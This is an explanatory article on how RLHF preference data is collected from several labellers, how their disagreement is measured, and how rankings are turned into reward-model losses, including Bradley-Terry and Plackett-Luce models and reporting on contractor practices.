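# Preference data from several labellers: how completions are ranked, how disagreement is measured, and how judgements are combined

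## What preference data is and why more than one person labels it

Preference data is a collection of human judgements about which of several texts is better. A typical entry contains a prompt (such as a question someone typed), two completions (a language model's outputs for that prompt), and a label showing which completion a person preferred. Such an entry is called a pairwise comparison, and the person who made the judgement is called a labeller. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these entries or more and use them to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

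Comparisons are practical to collect. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, and writing good answers by hand is slow, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as one of the main intuitions for why preference data works so well. He also warns that a label only records which of the two completions was preferred, and both may be wrong.

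The method predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a function to predict people's choices, then trained the agent to score highly on that function. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

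### From a prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later accounts treat as standard, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Training started from GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received and had no particular tendency to answer questions, and then proceeded in three steps.

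1. Labellers wrote model answers by hand, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result was a model that answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine completions from best to worst, and the researchers split each ranking into pairwise comparisons. On these they trained a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it takes in a prompt with a completion and puts out a single number, the score.
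3. On about 31,000 prompts the language model produced completions, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring completions became more likely.

Labellers take no part in the third step. Their judgements reach the language model only through the reward model's scores, so any information in those judgements that a single number cannot represent has already been lost.

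The third step also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of completion $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ for the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model at the start of this step. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd completions that score well but read badly, because the reward model only approximates what people like.

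Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. These results led others in the field to follow the same procedure. However, Ouyang and colleagues say that it fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values more broadly.

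Training methods have changed a lot since 2022. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimization, solves the same optimisation problem more simply. Language models also now supply many of the preference judgements. Lambert describes the evidence on this as mixed, because academic work finds that machine-made preferences do about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

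### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

Comparisons contain no scores, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one completion to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

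If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a labeller prefers A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A two-point lead gives 88% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. As in chess, only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every completion's score changes none of the probabilities.

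Training runs the formula backwards. A labeller has preferred one completion, with score $r_c$ (for "chosen"), to another with score $r_r$ ("rejected"), and the loss for that comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the labeller's choice:

$$\text{loss} \;=\; -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

If the reward model scores the chosen completion one point above the other, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If it scores the chosen completion one point below, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. Each training step changes the reward model's weights to reduce the loss, which raises the chosen completion's score relative to the other's. The push is stronger when the scores contradict the labeller's choice, in proportion to 0.73 when the chosen completion is a point behind and 0.27 when it is a point ahead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026),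 a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It says that people use the Bradley-Terry model because it yields a simple loss, and that the model should not be taken to capture every source of variation in preferences.

One score per item is a strong assumption. If A is one point ahead of B, and B is one point ahead of C, then A must beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody ever compared them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from anonymous models and each model gets one Bradley-Terry score. They found that it fails systematically for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their records against the same other models implied 60.3%.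 The error is modest and barely changes the order of the leaderboard. These scores also rate whole models across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one completion to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that the finding extends to reward models.

The Bradley-Terry model has a more serious limitation for studying labeller disagreement, which is that the score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the completion but not on who is judging. A 73% probability of preferring A to B could therefore mean that a single labeller wavers, picking A on 73 occasions out of 100, or that 73 labellers out of 100 pick A every time while the other 27 pick B every time. The model gives A and B the same one-point gap in score in both cases.

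Christiano and colleagues had a single judge in mind, whom they called "the human". They allowed for a 10% chance that this person answered at random, because people sometimes slip even when the better clip is obvious. RLHF for language models kept the formula but used many labellers, so variation that once looked like one person's slips might now reflect lasting differences between people. According to the language research reviewed in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), disagreement between labellers can come from ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation or differing values, and so is not merely measurement error. The standard practice is still to fit one reward model to everyone's pooled judgements.

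The effect of a split among labellers also depends on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model produces two completions equally often, and 60% of judgements favour one of them. The corresponding score gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. A language model that exactly maximises the objective above would multiply each completion's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale. At $\beta = 1$, that model reproduces the 60/40 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, it produces the favoured completion about 58 times as often as the other. Real training does not reach the exact maximum, but the calculation shows why a reward model's handling of a 60/40 split matters, since a modest majority among labellers can lead to near-uniform behaviour in the trained model.

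### One label per item, or several

Developers use many labellers because there is a lot to label. InstructGPT's team had about 40 contractors, or roughly 800 rankings each at one ranking per prompt. Developers also hope that a variety of people will give a steadier signal than any one person. Neither reason requires two people to label the same item, and in most RLHF data only one person labels each item. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, used a dataset with four labels on every pair, but kept one randomly chosen label per pair in its training set to imitate typical data collection.

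"Several labellers" can mean that many people each label different items, or that many people label the same item. Only the second lets researchers directly measure how much labellers disagree about an item.

If Ann prefers the longer completion to a question about tax and Ben prefers the shorter completion to a question about cooking, they may have different tastes. Or the tax question may have needed a long answer and the cooking question a short one, and Ann and Ben would have agreed on both. An analyst can't tell which from these two judgements alone. If the dataset records who made each judgement, and each person made hundreds, the analyst can look for patterns, such as Ann choosing the longer completion far more often than Ben. This evidence is indirect and depends on the assumption that Ann and Ben saw similar items. The analyst can observe a disagreement directly only when both of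 them judge the same pair.

Only some public datasets contain several people's judgements of the same item. For *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) needed data in which two groups of people had judged the same items, and two of the four datasets tried could not support the analysis. MultiPref was suitable because it has 10,461 pairs of completions, each with two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, was unsuitable because it assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. HelpSteer2 was unsuitable because its publishers released averaged scores without saying who gave which, so any disagreement is lost. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also needed at least two independent judgements of each item, but many open datasets have a varied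 set of labellers who each rated different completions.

Detecting disagreement takes at least two labels per pair, and with just two, the share of labellers who preferred completion A can only be none, half or all. Disagreement is common in datasets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. A dataset with one label per pair would have recorded only one of the two opinions, so the disagreement would not have been visible.

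### Five labellers and three completions

In an invented example, a user asks a language model, "How do I keep fresh basil?" and it gives three completions. Completion A is long and covers cut stems, potted plants, freezing and drying. Completion B is a short instruction to put the stems in a glass of water and leave it out of the fridge. Completion C is a question about whether the basil is cut or growing in a pot. Five labellers rank all three.

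| Labellers | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the five | A | B | C |
| Two of the five | B | C | A |

It's possible that none of the five labellers made a mistake. Three of them like a thorough answer and find a question the least useful reply. The other two want something quick and would rather answer a short question than read a long answer about herbs.

All five people prefer B to C. Three rank A first, so a majority prefers it to both B and C, but the other two rank it last. The reward model assigns each completion a single score, so it cannot place A both first and last. If A gets the highest score, reinforcement learning will push the language model towards long answers, which two of the five like least. If B scores highest, the model will learn to be brief, even though three people's first choice was the long answer. The scores that standard training would produce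 depend on how the rankings enter the loss, and they are not obvious from the table.

The reward model could also be trained on the majority's view, treating the two dissenters as noise, or on the 3–2 split itself. Or it could represent two kinds of reader instead of giving a single score. Each choice leads to a different language model from the same fifteen marks made by these five people.

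## Who ranks the completions and how the task is set

The five people in the basil example ranked the answers by their own tastes. Paid labellers have less freedom. An employer picks them, tells them what counts as a good answer, and decides whether they choose between two completions, rank a list or score each one separately. These choices affect how much the labellers disagree, and some remove disagreement before anyone labels training data.

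### InstructGPT's labelling team

Ouyang and colleagues described their hiring for InstructGPT in detail. They found their 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

1. They marked which texts in a set were sensitive, for instance because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers compared these marks with their own.
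2. They ranked several completions by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
3. They wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed some nuance, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7.
4. They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so the researchers used this question to help cover a wide range of groups.

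The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time on the first two parts and earned a grade of 6 on the third, but these were soft cutoffs and they used their judgement to make the final choice. Of the 19 labellers who later answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

The ranking test filtered out some disagreement in advance. Suppose the researchers had ranked the basil completions A, B, C. The two labellers who preferred B, C, A would have matched them on only one of the three pairs, B over C. On a test full of such prompts, they would have scored 33%, far below the cutoff, although neither had misread anything. Scores on such a test don't distinguish careless candidates from careful ones whose tastes differ from the researchers'.

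Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their team was unusual by hiring a second group from the same vendors without the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. That is reassuring, but InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at following instructions, and a choice between two decent answers would have been a harder test. The researchers also trained reward models on preferences from four fifths of their labellers and tested them on preferences from the rest. Accuracy fell slightly, from 72.4% on labellers in the training set to 69.6% on the others, but all of these labellers belonged to the same team.

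Labellers worked from written instructions that described a good completion as helpful, truthful and harmless. Some of their examples covered overly long or rambling answers, which counted against a completion, and requests for clarification, which were a good response to an instruction that was too confusing. These rules don't settle how to rank answers to the basil question, because people can differ on whether four ways of storing basil are too many, or on whether the question was confusing.

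The order of priority also changed during the project. Helpfulness to the user came first while labellers were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first in the final evaluations. The exception was a completion that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. A labeller could therefore follow the instructions correctly both times and rank the same pair in opposite orders. The researchers also rewrote other instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent, so labels from different stages of the project may reflect slightly different criteria.

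When the instructions didn't cover a case, labellers asked in a shared chat room and the researchers answered. The researchers' preferences entered the data through these answers and the instructions. Labellers could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear or if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Both practices probably made labellers agree more in the data than they would have on their own, since they all saw the same answers on hard cases and skipping removed some prompts that people would have read differently.

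Labellers could also tie two completions in a ranking, for example when both were harmful in different ways and it was unclear which would hurt the user more. The researchers dropped these ties before training the reward model. If a labeller ranked four completions and tied two of them, five of the six possible pairs went into training. The reward model was therefore not trained on the labeller's judgement that the tied completions deserved similar scores.

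Only one contractor labelled most of the comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues put down to cost and list among their limitations.

### OpenAI's contractors in 2026

What is known of OpenAI's more recent practice comes largely from journalists. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, drew on leaked internal documents and on an anonymous person who works with the prompts. Project Lily is OpenAI's name for work in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and then does three things:

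1. They read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. They write a summary of what they think the user wanted.
3. They rate and critique a set of completions to that prompt.

According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises Cox's report, the ratings run from one to seven.

The written summary is useful for studying disagreement. InstructGPT's labellers also had to infer what the user wanted, but they did not write it down. If two labellers rate a completion differently and their summaries also differ, they probably read the request differently, but if the summaries match, they more likely differ in taste. Lily's labellers also sometimes get an overview of the user's past activity with ChatGPT, whereas Ouyang and colleagues say that their labellers could not see the context of a prompt.

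One OpenAI instruction guide for this project specifies writing that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and the contractors are training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, another summary of the report, gives the example that ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not that "as a chef" it likes to do something. The labellers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. A low rating from Lily may therefore reflect a breach of OpenAI's style rules rather than the labeller's own dislike, and labellers who apply the same rule will agree for that reason.

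Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of 404 Media's report, Anthropic said it does this only for users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models, and only after removing account identifiers such as email addresses. This confirms that people read some conversations, but not whether they rank completions, score them or do something else.

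### Labellers who use AI or choose at random

A week later, Cox (2026) published a second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, based on further internal documents and on three anonymous contractors who work on OpenAI projects. According to one of the documents, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. A chat room with the researchers is hardly practical at that size, and some contractors are assigned to review other contractors' work.

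OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI for their labelling. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using it, and one said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts show that some labellers use AI, but not how common this is.

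The people who check whether labellers used AI have to rely on their own judgement, because their instructions rule out detection software as unreliable. They are also forbidden to tell a labeller what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI such as frequent dashes, and work finished very quickly. Most of these signs depend on written critiques, so if a labeller only clicks on the better of two completions, speed may be the only sign left.

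Comparing labellers with one another might not expose AI use either. In an experiment described below, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) asked four people to choose between the same two completions. The fourth person's choices matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, and the choices of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, matched it 60.5% of the time. A labeller who copied the model's answers would have looked almost normal on that measure. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) found that language models tended to agree with each other more than human labellers did. If several labellers secretly relied on AI, the agreement rate could therefore rise even though the data contained fewer human opinions.

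Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst completion. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

A simple calculation shows how far that is true. Suppose honest labellers prefer completion A to completion B 90% of the time, and a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels comes from people who choose at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

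$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 0.9 \;+\; \varepsilon \times 0.5$$

If a tenth of the labels are random, A's share falls to 86%, and the gap between the two scores under the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 2.20 to 1.82. If the same tenth comes from people who reverse their honest choice, A's share falls to 82% and the gap to 1.52. A still wins in both cases, and one such person among hundreds of labellers would barely change the scores. But bad labels are hard to spot, because a single label on a pair can't be compared with others, and when a pair has several labels, a random choice looks just like a sincere difference of opinion.

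### Working conditions

The contractor who shared the termination letter told Cox that they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. That is one person's explanation, but there is wider evidence that many labellers work under poor conditions. The union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics.

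Not everyone in this survey compares completions, since data work also includes jobs such as rating search results. Pay also varies a lot. Tom's Hardware reports a rate of over $50 an hour for Project Lily, but a labeller on that project still called the work "very rote" and said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

Such conditions could change labels. A labeller with two minutes to compare two long answers may judge by length or layout because there is no time to check the facts. If a guideline changes in March, two people who judged the same pair in February and April may disagree only because they followed different rules. A labeller who doesn't know how the employer measures quality may try to guess what the reviewer would pick, which produces agreement between labellers who don't share an opinion. People who earn money only while tasks last have a reason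 to hurry if the pay is per task, or to avoid hard tasks that might count against them.

These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The union argues that poor conditions lead to riskier AI systems, but it relies on workers' accounts of their jobs, not on a comparison of labels produced under good and bad conditions. Ouyang and colleagues offer slightly more direct evidence about instructions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers, and they suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what is known. They did not test this by changing the instruction, and they say the effect of instructions and interfaces on the data needs more study.

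Employers' own surveys of labellers may give too positive a picture. All 19 respondents to OpenAI's 2022 survey agreed that their instructions were clear, and about 90% agreed that the pay was fair, but fewer than half of the team's roughly 40 members replied. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), Google researchers gave six in-house labellers a new tool for highlighting words while they judged summaries. All six said in written feedback that the tool was useful, but usage records showed that one had never highlighted a word. The researchers suggest that labellers may praise a new tool because they want to keep their jobs.

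### Choosing, ranking and scoring

The best evidence on how task set-up changes labels concerns the form of the question. Labellers may choose between two completions, sometimes with the option to call them equal or to rate how much better one is. They may instead score each completion separately, and a researcher can then derive preferences by comparing the scores.

Ouyang and colleagues used ranking to collect comparisons faster, since ordering nine completions gives 36 pairs and a labeller has to read each completion only once. But ordering a list is harder than picking a favourite. Gooding and colleagues had six labellers first choose the best of five summaries, and later rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. Each condition had 500 documents, with three labellers per document. Ranking took longer than choosing the best summary, and agreement on the best summary fell from an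 average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

That drop may not be due to ranking. The labellers had used the old interface for six months, and the second condition introduced the highlighting tool along with the new task. Average kappa recovered to 0.52 in the last 100 judgements of that condition, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop.

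Scoring produces many ties. A labeller who would choose completion A over B might still give both a 6 out of 7. People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 5 means the same as another's 6. Asking labellers to choose between two completions avoids both problems, but it doesn't show whether both were excellent or both were poor.

Bansal and colleagues measured how often scores and pair choices conflict. They took 500 pairs of completions from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and paid 26 workers on the online task site Amazon Mechanical Turk $18 an hour to judge them. Thirteen workers chose between the two completions in each pair or marked them "equal". The other thirteen scored the same 1,000 completions one at a time from 1 to 7. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgements. They then converted the scores into preferences,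 counting pairs with matching scores as equal.

| | Choice: equal | Choice: first | Choice: second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs (the diagonal from top left to bottom right), so Bansal and colleagues describe them as conflicting in about 60% of cases. If each method gave its answers in the same proportions but at random, the two would match on about 33% of pairs.

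Most of the conflict involves ties, though. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a winner and the other produced a tie. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. Whether a tie against a win should count as a full conflict is debatable, and the researchers gave it half credit when they calculated the 62.7% agreement between people. By that rule, scores and choices match 63% of the time, about as often as one person matches a majority of three using the same method. The comparison is imperfect, because combining three people's answers on both sides ought to raise the match, but it suggests that the 60% figure exaggerates the effect of the format.

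Another reason for caution is that different people did the scoring and the choosing, so some of the conflict must be ordinary disagreement between people. Rounding may also have added ties, because the researchers describe rounding average scores to whole numbers when they combined several people's marks. If they did so here, averages of 4.7 and 5.3 both became 5.

The format still seems to have changed what people noticed. In one example, people choosing between two completions preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People scoring them separately marked the denser one down heavily because it seemed not to follow the task instructions, and gave the other an average score. Bansal and colleagues also asked for scores on both completions side by side, using the same scale. Preferences based on these scores differed from those based on separate scores in 58% of 500 cases.

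They also trained one reward model on scores and another on pairwise choices, with GPT-3.5-Turbo supplying the judgements, and used each to pick the best of 64 completions from Alpaca-7B. Human judges then compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model. A random completion from Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of these comparisons. The reward model trained on scores raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%. When people scored the answers separately instead, the gains were 5 points for the model trained on scores and 4.3 points for the one trained on choices. The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on it. The result for choices supports this, but the 0.7-point difference under scoring is too small to add much support.

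Dsouza and Kovatchev removed a major weakness of this design by having the same people use both formats. They recruited 33 graduate students in computer science and took 720 prompts, each with two completions, from a public Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each item. They scored each completion on its own from 1 to 5. At another time, with the items in a new order, they chose between the two completions or marked no preference. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

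Two students gave the same preference on 59% of items when they chose directly, and on 54% when the researchers inferred their preferences from scores. Agreement was almost the same in both formats after correction for chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common belief that pairwise choices give more reliable data than scores.

Individual students were not very consistent across the formats. A student's scores and choices gave the same preference only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed within one format. Students picked opposite winners in the two formats in 12% of cases, close to the 14.2% that Bansal and colleagues found with different people. The rest of the mismatch again came from ties. Some of the mismatch may come from students changing their minds rather than from the format, but the two can't be separated because no student repeated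 a task in the same format.

The formats also differed in which items looked controversial. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labellers' ratings were at least three points apart. About 10% of completions were ambiguous under scoring, and 13% of pairs under direct choice. Only about a quarter of the ambiguous items in one format were also ambiguous in the other. They conclude that disagreement depends more on how the task is set than on the items. With just two labels per item, chance would have produced some of this mismatch even if both rounds had used the same format. Still, a developer looking for prompts that divide people could get quite a different list by asking for scores instead of choices.

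## How a ranking becomes pairwise comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers' rankings for InstructGPT into every pair that each ranking implies, so A over B over C became three training examples: A over B, A over C, and B over C. Statisticians call this rank-breaking. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, define it as extracting pairwise comparisons from people's orderings and then fitting them as if they were independent.

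A ranking of $K$ completions contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, because each completion is paired with $K-1$ others and multiplying $K$ by $K-1$ counts every pair twice. Four completions give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so ranking nine instead of four gives the developer six times as many comparisons while the labeller reads a little over twice as much text.

The gain in information is smaller than that. Nine completions can come in 9!, or 362,880, different orders, so a ranking of nine carries at most $\log_2(9!)$, about 18.5 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Thirty-six independent answers could carry 36 bits. In fact, eight of the comparisons are enough to fix the whole ranking: first over second, second over third, and so on down to eighth over ninth. The other 28 follow from these. (Nobody could ask only those eight questions, because the neighbours aren't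 known until the ranking exists. Sorting nine completions one pair at a time takes at least 19 questions in the worst case.)

A single mistake in a ranking can also produce several wrong comparisons. Suppose a labeller overlooks a false claim in one completion and ranks it first when it belongs fifth. That mistake reverses four pairs. If four different people had each judged one of those pairs, all four would have had to make a mistake to produce the same result.

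### InstructGPT's loss

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made their reward model overfit, meaning that it learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They attributed this to the strong correlation between comparisons from the same ranking. In a ranking of nine, each completion appears in eight comparisons, so after shuffling it can contribute to eight separate updates to the model's weights. The model already tended to overfit if it was trained on the data more than once, and shuffling had a similar effect within a single pass.

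A likely reason is that pairs from one ranking never contradict each other. Once the reward model has memorised the order of nine completions, it can reduce the loss on all 36 pairs by spreading the nine scores further apart. If only one person ranked those completions, no label in the data makes the loss rise as the gaps widen.

The remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. For one ranked prompt, the loss is

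$$\text{loss} \;=\; -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

where $\binom{K}{2}$ is another way to write $K(K-1)/2$, the number of pairs. Each term in the sum is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for one pair. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model stopped overfitting and that its accuracy on validation data improved a lot.

This arrangement also saves computation. The reward model scores each of the nine completions once and uses those scores in all 36 comparisons. If each comparison were a separate training example, the model would have to score both completions every time. In the main text of the conference version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues mention only this saving, so a reader could think it was the only reason for the grouping.

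The fraction in front of the sum turns it into an average, so each prompt has the same total weight. Without the fraction, as Lambert explains, prompts with more completions would contribute more to the total loss because they produce more pairs. Each pair from a ranking of nine gets a weight of 1/36, and each pair from a ranking of four gets 1/6.

### The Plackett-Luce model

Another option is to skip the pairs and assign a probability to the ranking as a whole. The Plackett-Luce model does this by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all the completions, then the best of those that remain, and continues until only one is left. At each step, the chance of picking a completion is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its score. If $r_1$ is the score of the completion in first place, $r_2$ the score of the one in second place, and so on, the probability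 of the ranking is

$$P \;=\; \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k}+e^{r_{k+1}}+\dots+e^{r_K}}$$

With two completions, there is a single choice and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose completions A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0. Raising $e$ to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The labeller picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665, and then picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486.

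Rank-breaking instead multiplies three pair probabilities: 0.731 for A over B, 0.881 for A over C and 0.731 for B over C. The product is 0.471, which is close to 0.486, but the differences are larger for some of the other rankings.

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Product of three pair probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
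| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.873 |

The products add up to only 0.873 because three independent judgements don't have to form a ranking. A labeller who judged each pair independently could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle has a probability of 0.064 here, and so does the opposite cycle (B over A, C over B, A over C). Together they account for the missing 0.127. A labeller who submits a ranking can't produce a cycle, but the loss on separate pairs still assigns cycles some probability.

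Some researchers use the Plackett-Luce formula directly as a training loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) does this to train robots from rankings of short stretches of their behaviour. It describes rank-breaking as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure of the ranking.

Khetan and Oh give an equivalent description of the model that makes this joint structure easier to see. Each completion has a true score, and the labeller perceives that score plus some random noise, then sorts the completions by perceived score. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. Each completion's noise is drawn once for the whole ranking, so if the labeller overrates A, then A has an advantage over every other completion at once.

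Suppose three completions, A, B and C, are equally good. A beats B in half of rankings and beats C in half. A comes first in a third of rankings, which is two thirds of the rankings in which it beats B. Knowing that A beat B therefore raises the chance that A beat C from 1/2 to 2/3.

### How much the pairs are worth

Despite this dependence, using all the pairs eventually gives the right scores if labellers rank every completion they see and their rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. In the table, A comes above B in three rows, and their Plackett-Luce probabilities (0.486, 0.179 and 0.066) add up to 0.731, exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for a one-point gap. The same is true for the other two pairs, so each pair on its own follows the formula that the loss assumes. With enough rankings, the share of wins for each pair settles at the right value, and so do the scores. The dependence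 between pairs affects only how quickly this happens.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a version of this for reward models. They compared fitting all the pairs, as OpenAI did, with fitting the full Plackett-Luce formula. Both methods converge on the true scores, but with plenty of data the full formula gives estimates that vary less from sample to sample. Their guarantee for limited data looks worse for the full formula as $K$ grows, though they attribute this to a loose proof. They also assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, as if training adjusted only the last layer of the reward model, whereas OpenAI's training could change the other layers too.

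Fitting all the pairs can be only slightly less efficient than using the full formula. If many labellers rank the same nine completions, all equally good, a direct calculation of the variances shows that fitting the pairs needs about 14% more rankings to reach the same precision. For four completions, it needs about 6% more. These increases seem modest given that the pairwise loss is simple to compute, although the figures would differ for completions of unequal quality.

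By the same calculation, because the comparisons overlap, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine give about as much precision as 11 independent comparisons, and the six pairs from a ranking of four give about as much as 3.6. Treating all 36 pairs as independent would make the estimated variance of the scores 3.3 times too small.

By these figures, a ranking of nine completions deserves about three times the total weight of a ranking of four. InstructGPT's shuffled dataset gave it six times the weight, which overstated the evidence in long rankings, and the averaged loss understates that evidence by giving both rankings equal weight. Averaging could still be the better choice, because the calculation concerns one fixed set of completions, while a reward model has to work on prompts it has never seen. It may learn more from a new prompt than from more pairs on an old one.

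Khetan and Oh propose giving each pair in a ranking of $K$ completions the weight $1/(K-p)$, where $p$ is the winner's position. In a ranking of nine, each of the top completion's eight wins counts 1/8, while the eighth completion's single win over the ninth counts 1. Each step of the Plackett-Luce process then has the same total weight. In simulations with 1,024 items, where each simulated person saw 128 and ranked only their favourites, estimates using these weights were as accurate as those from the full formula and more accurate than those using equal weights.

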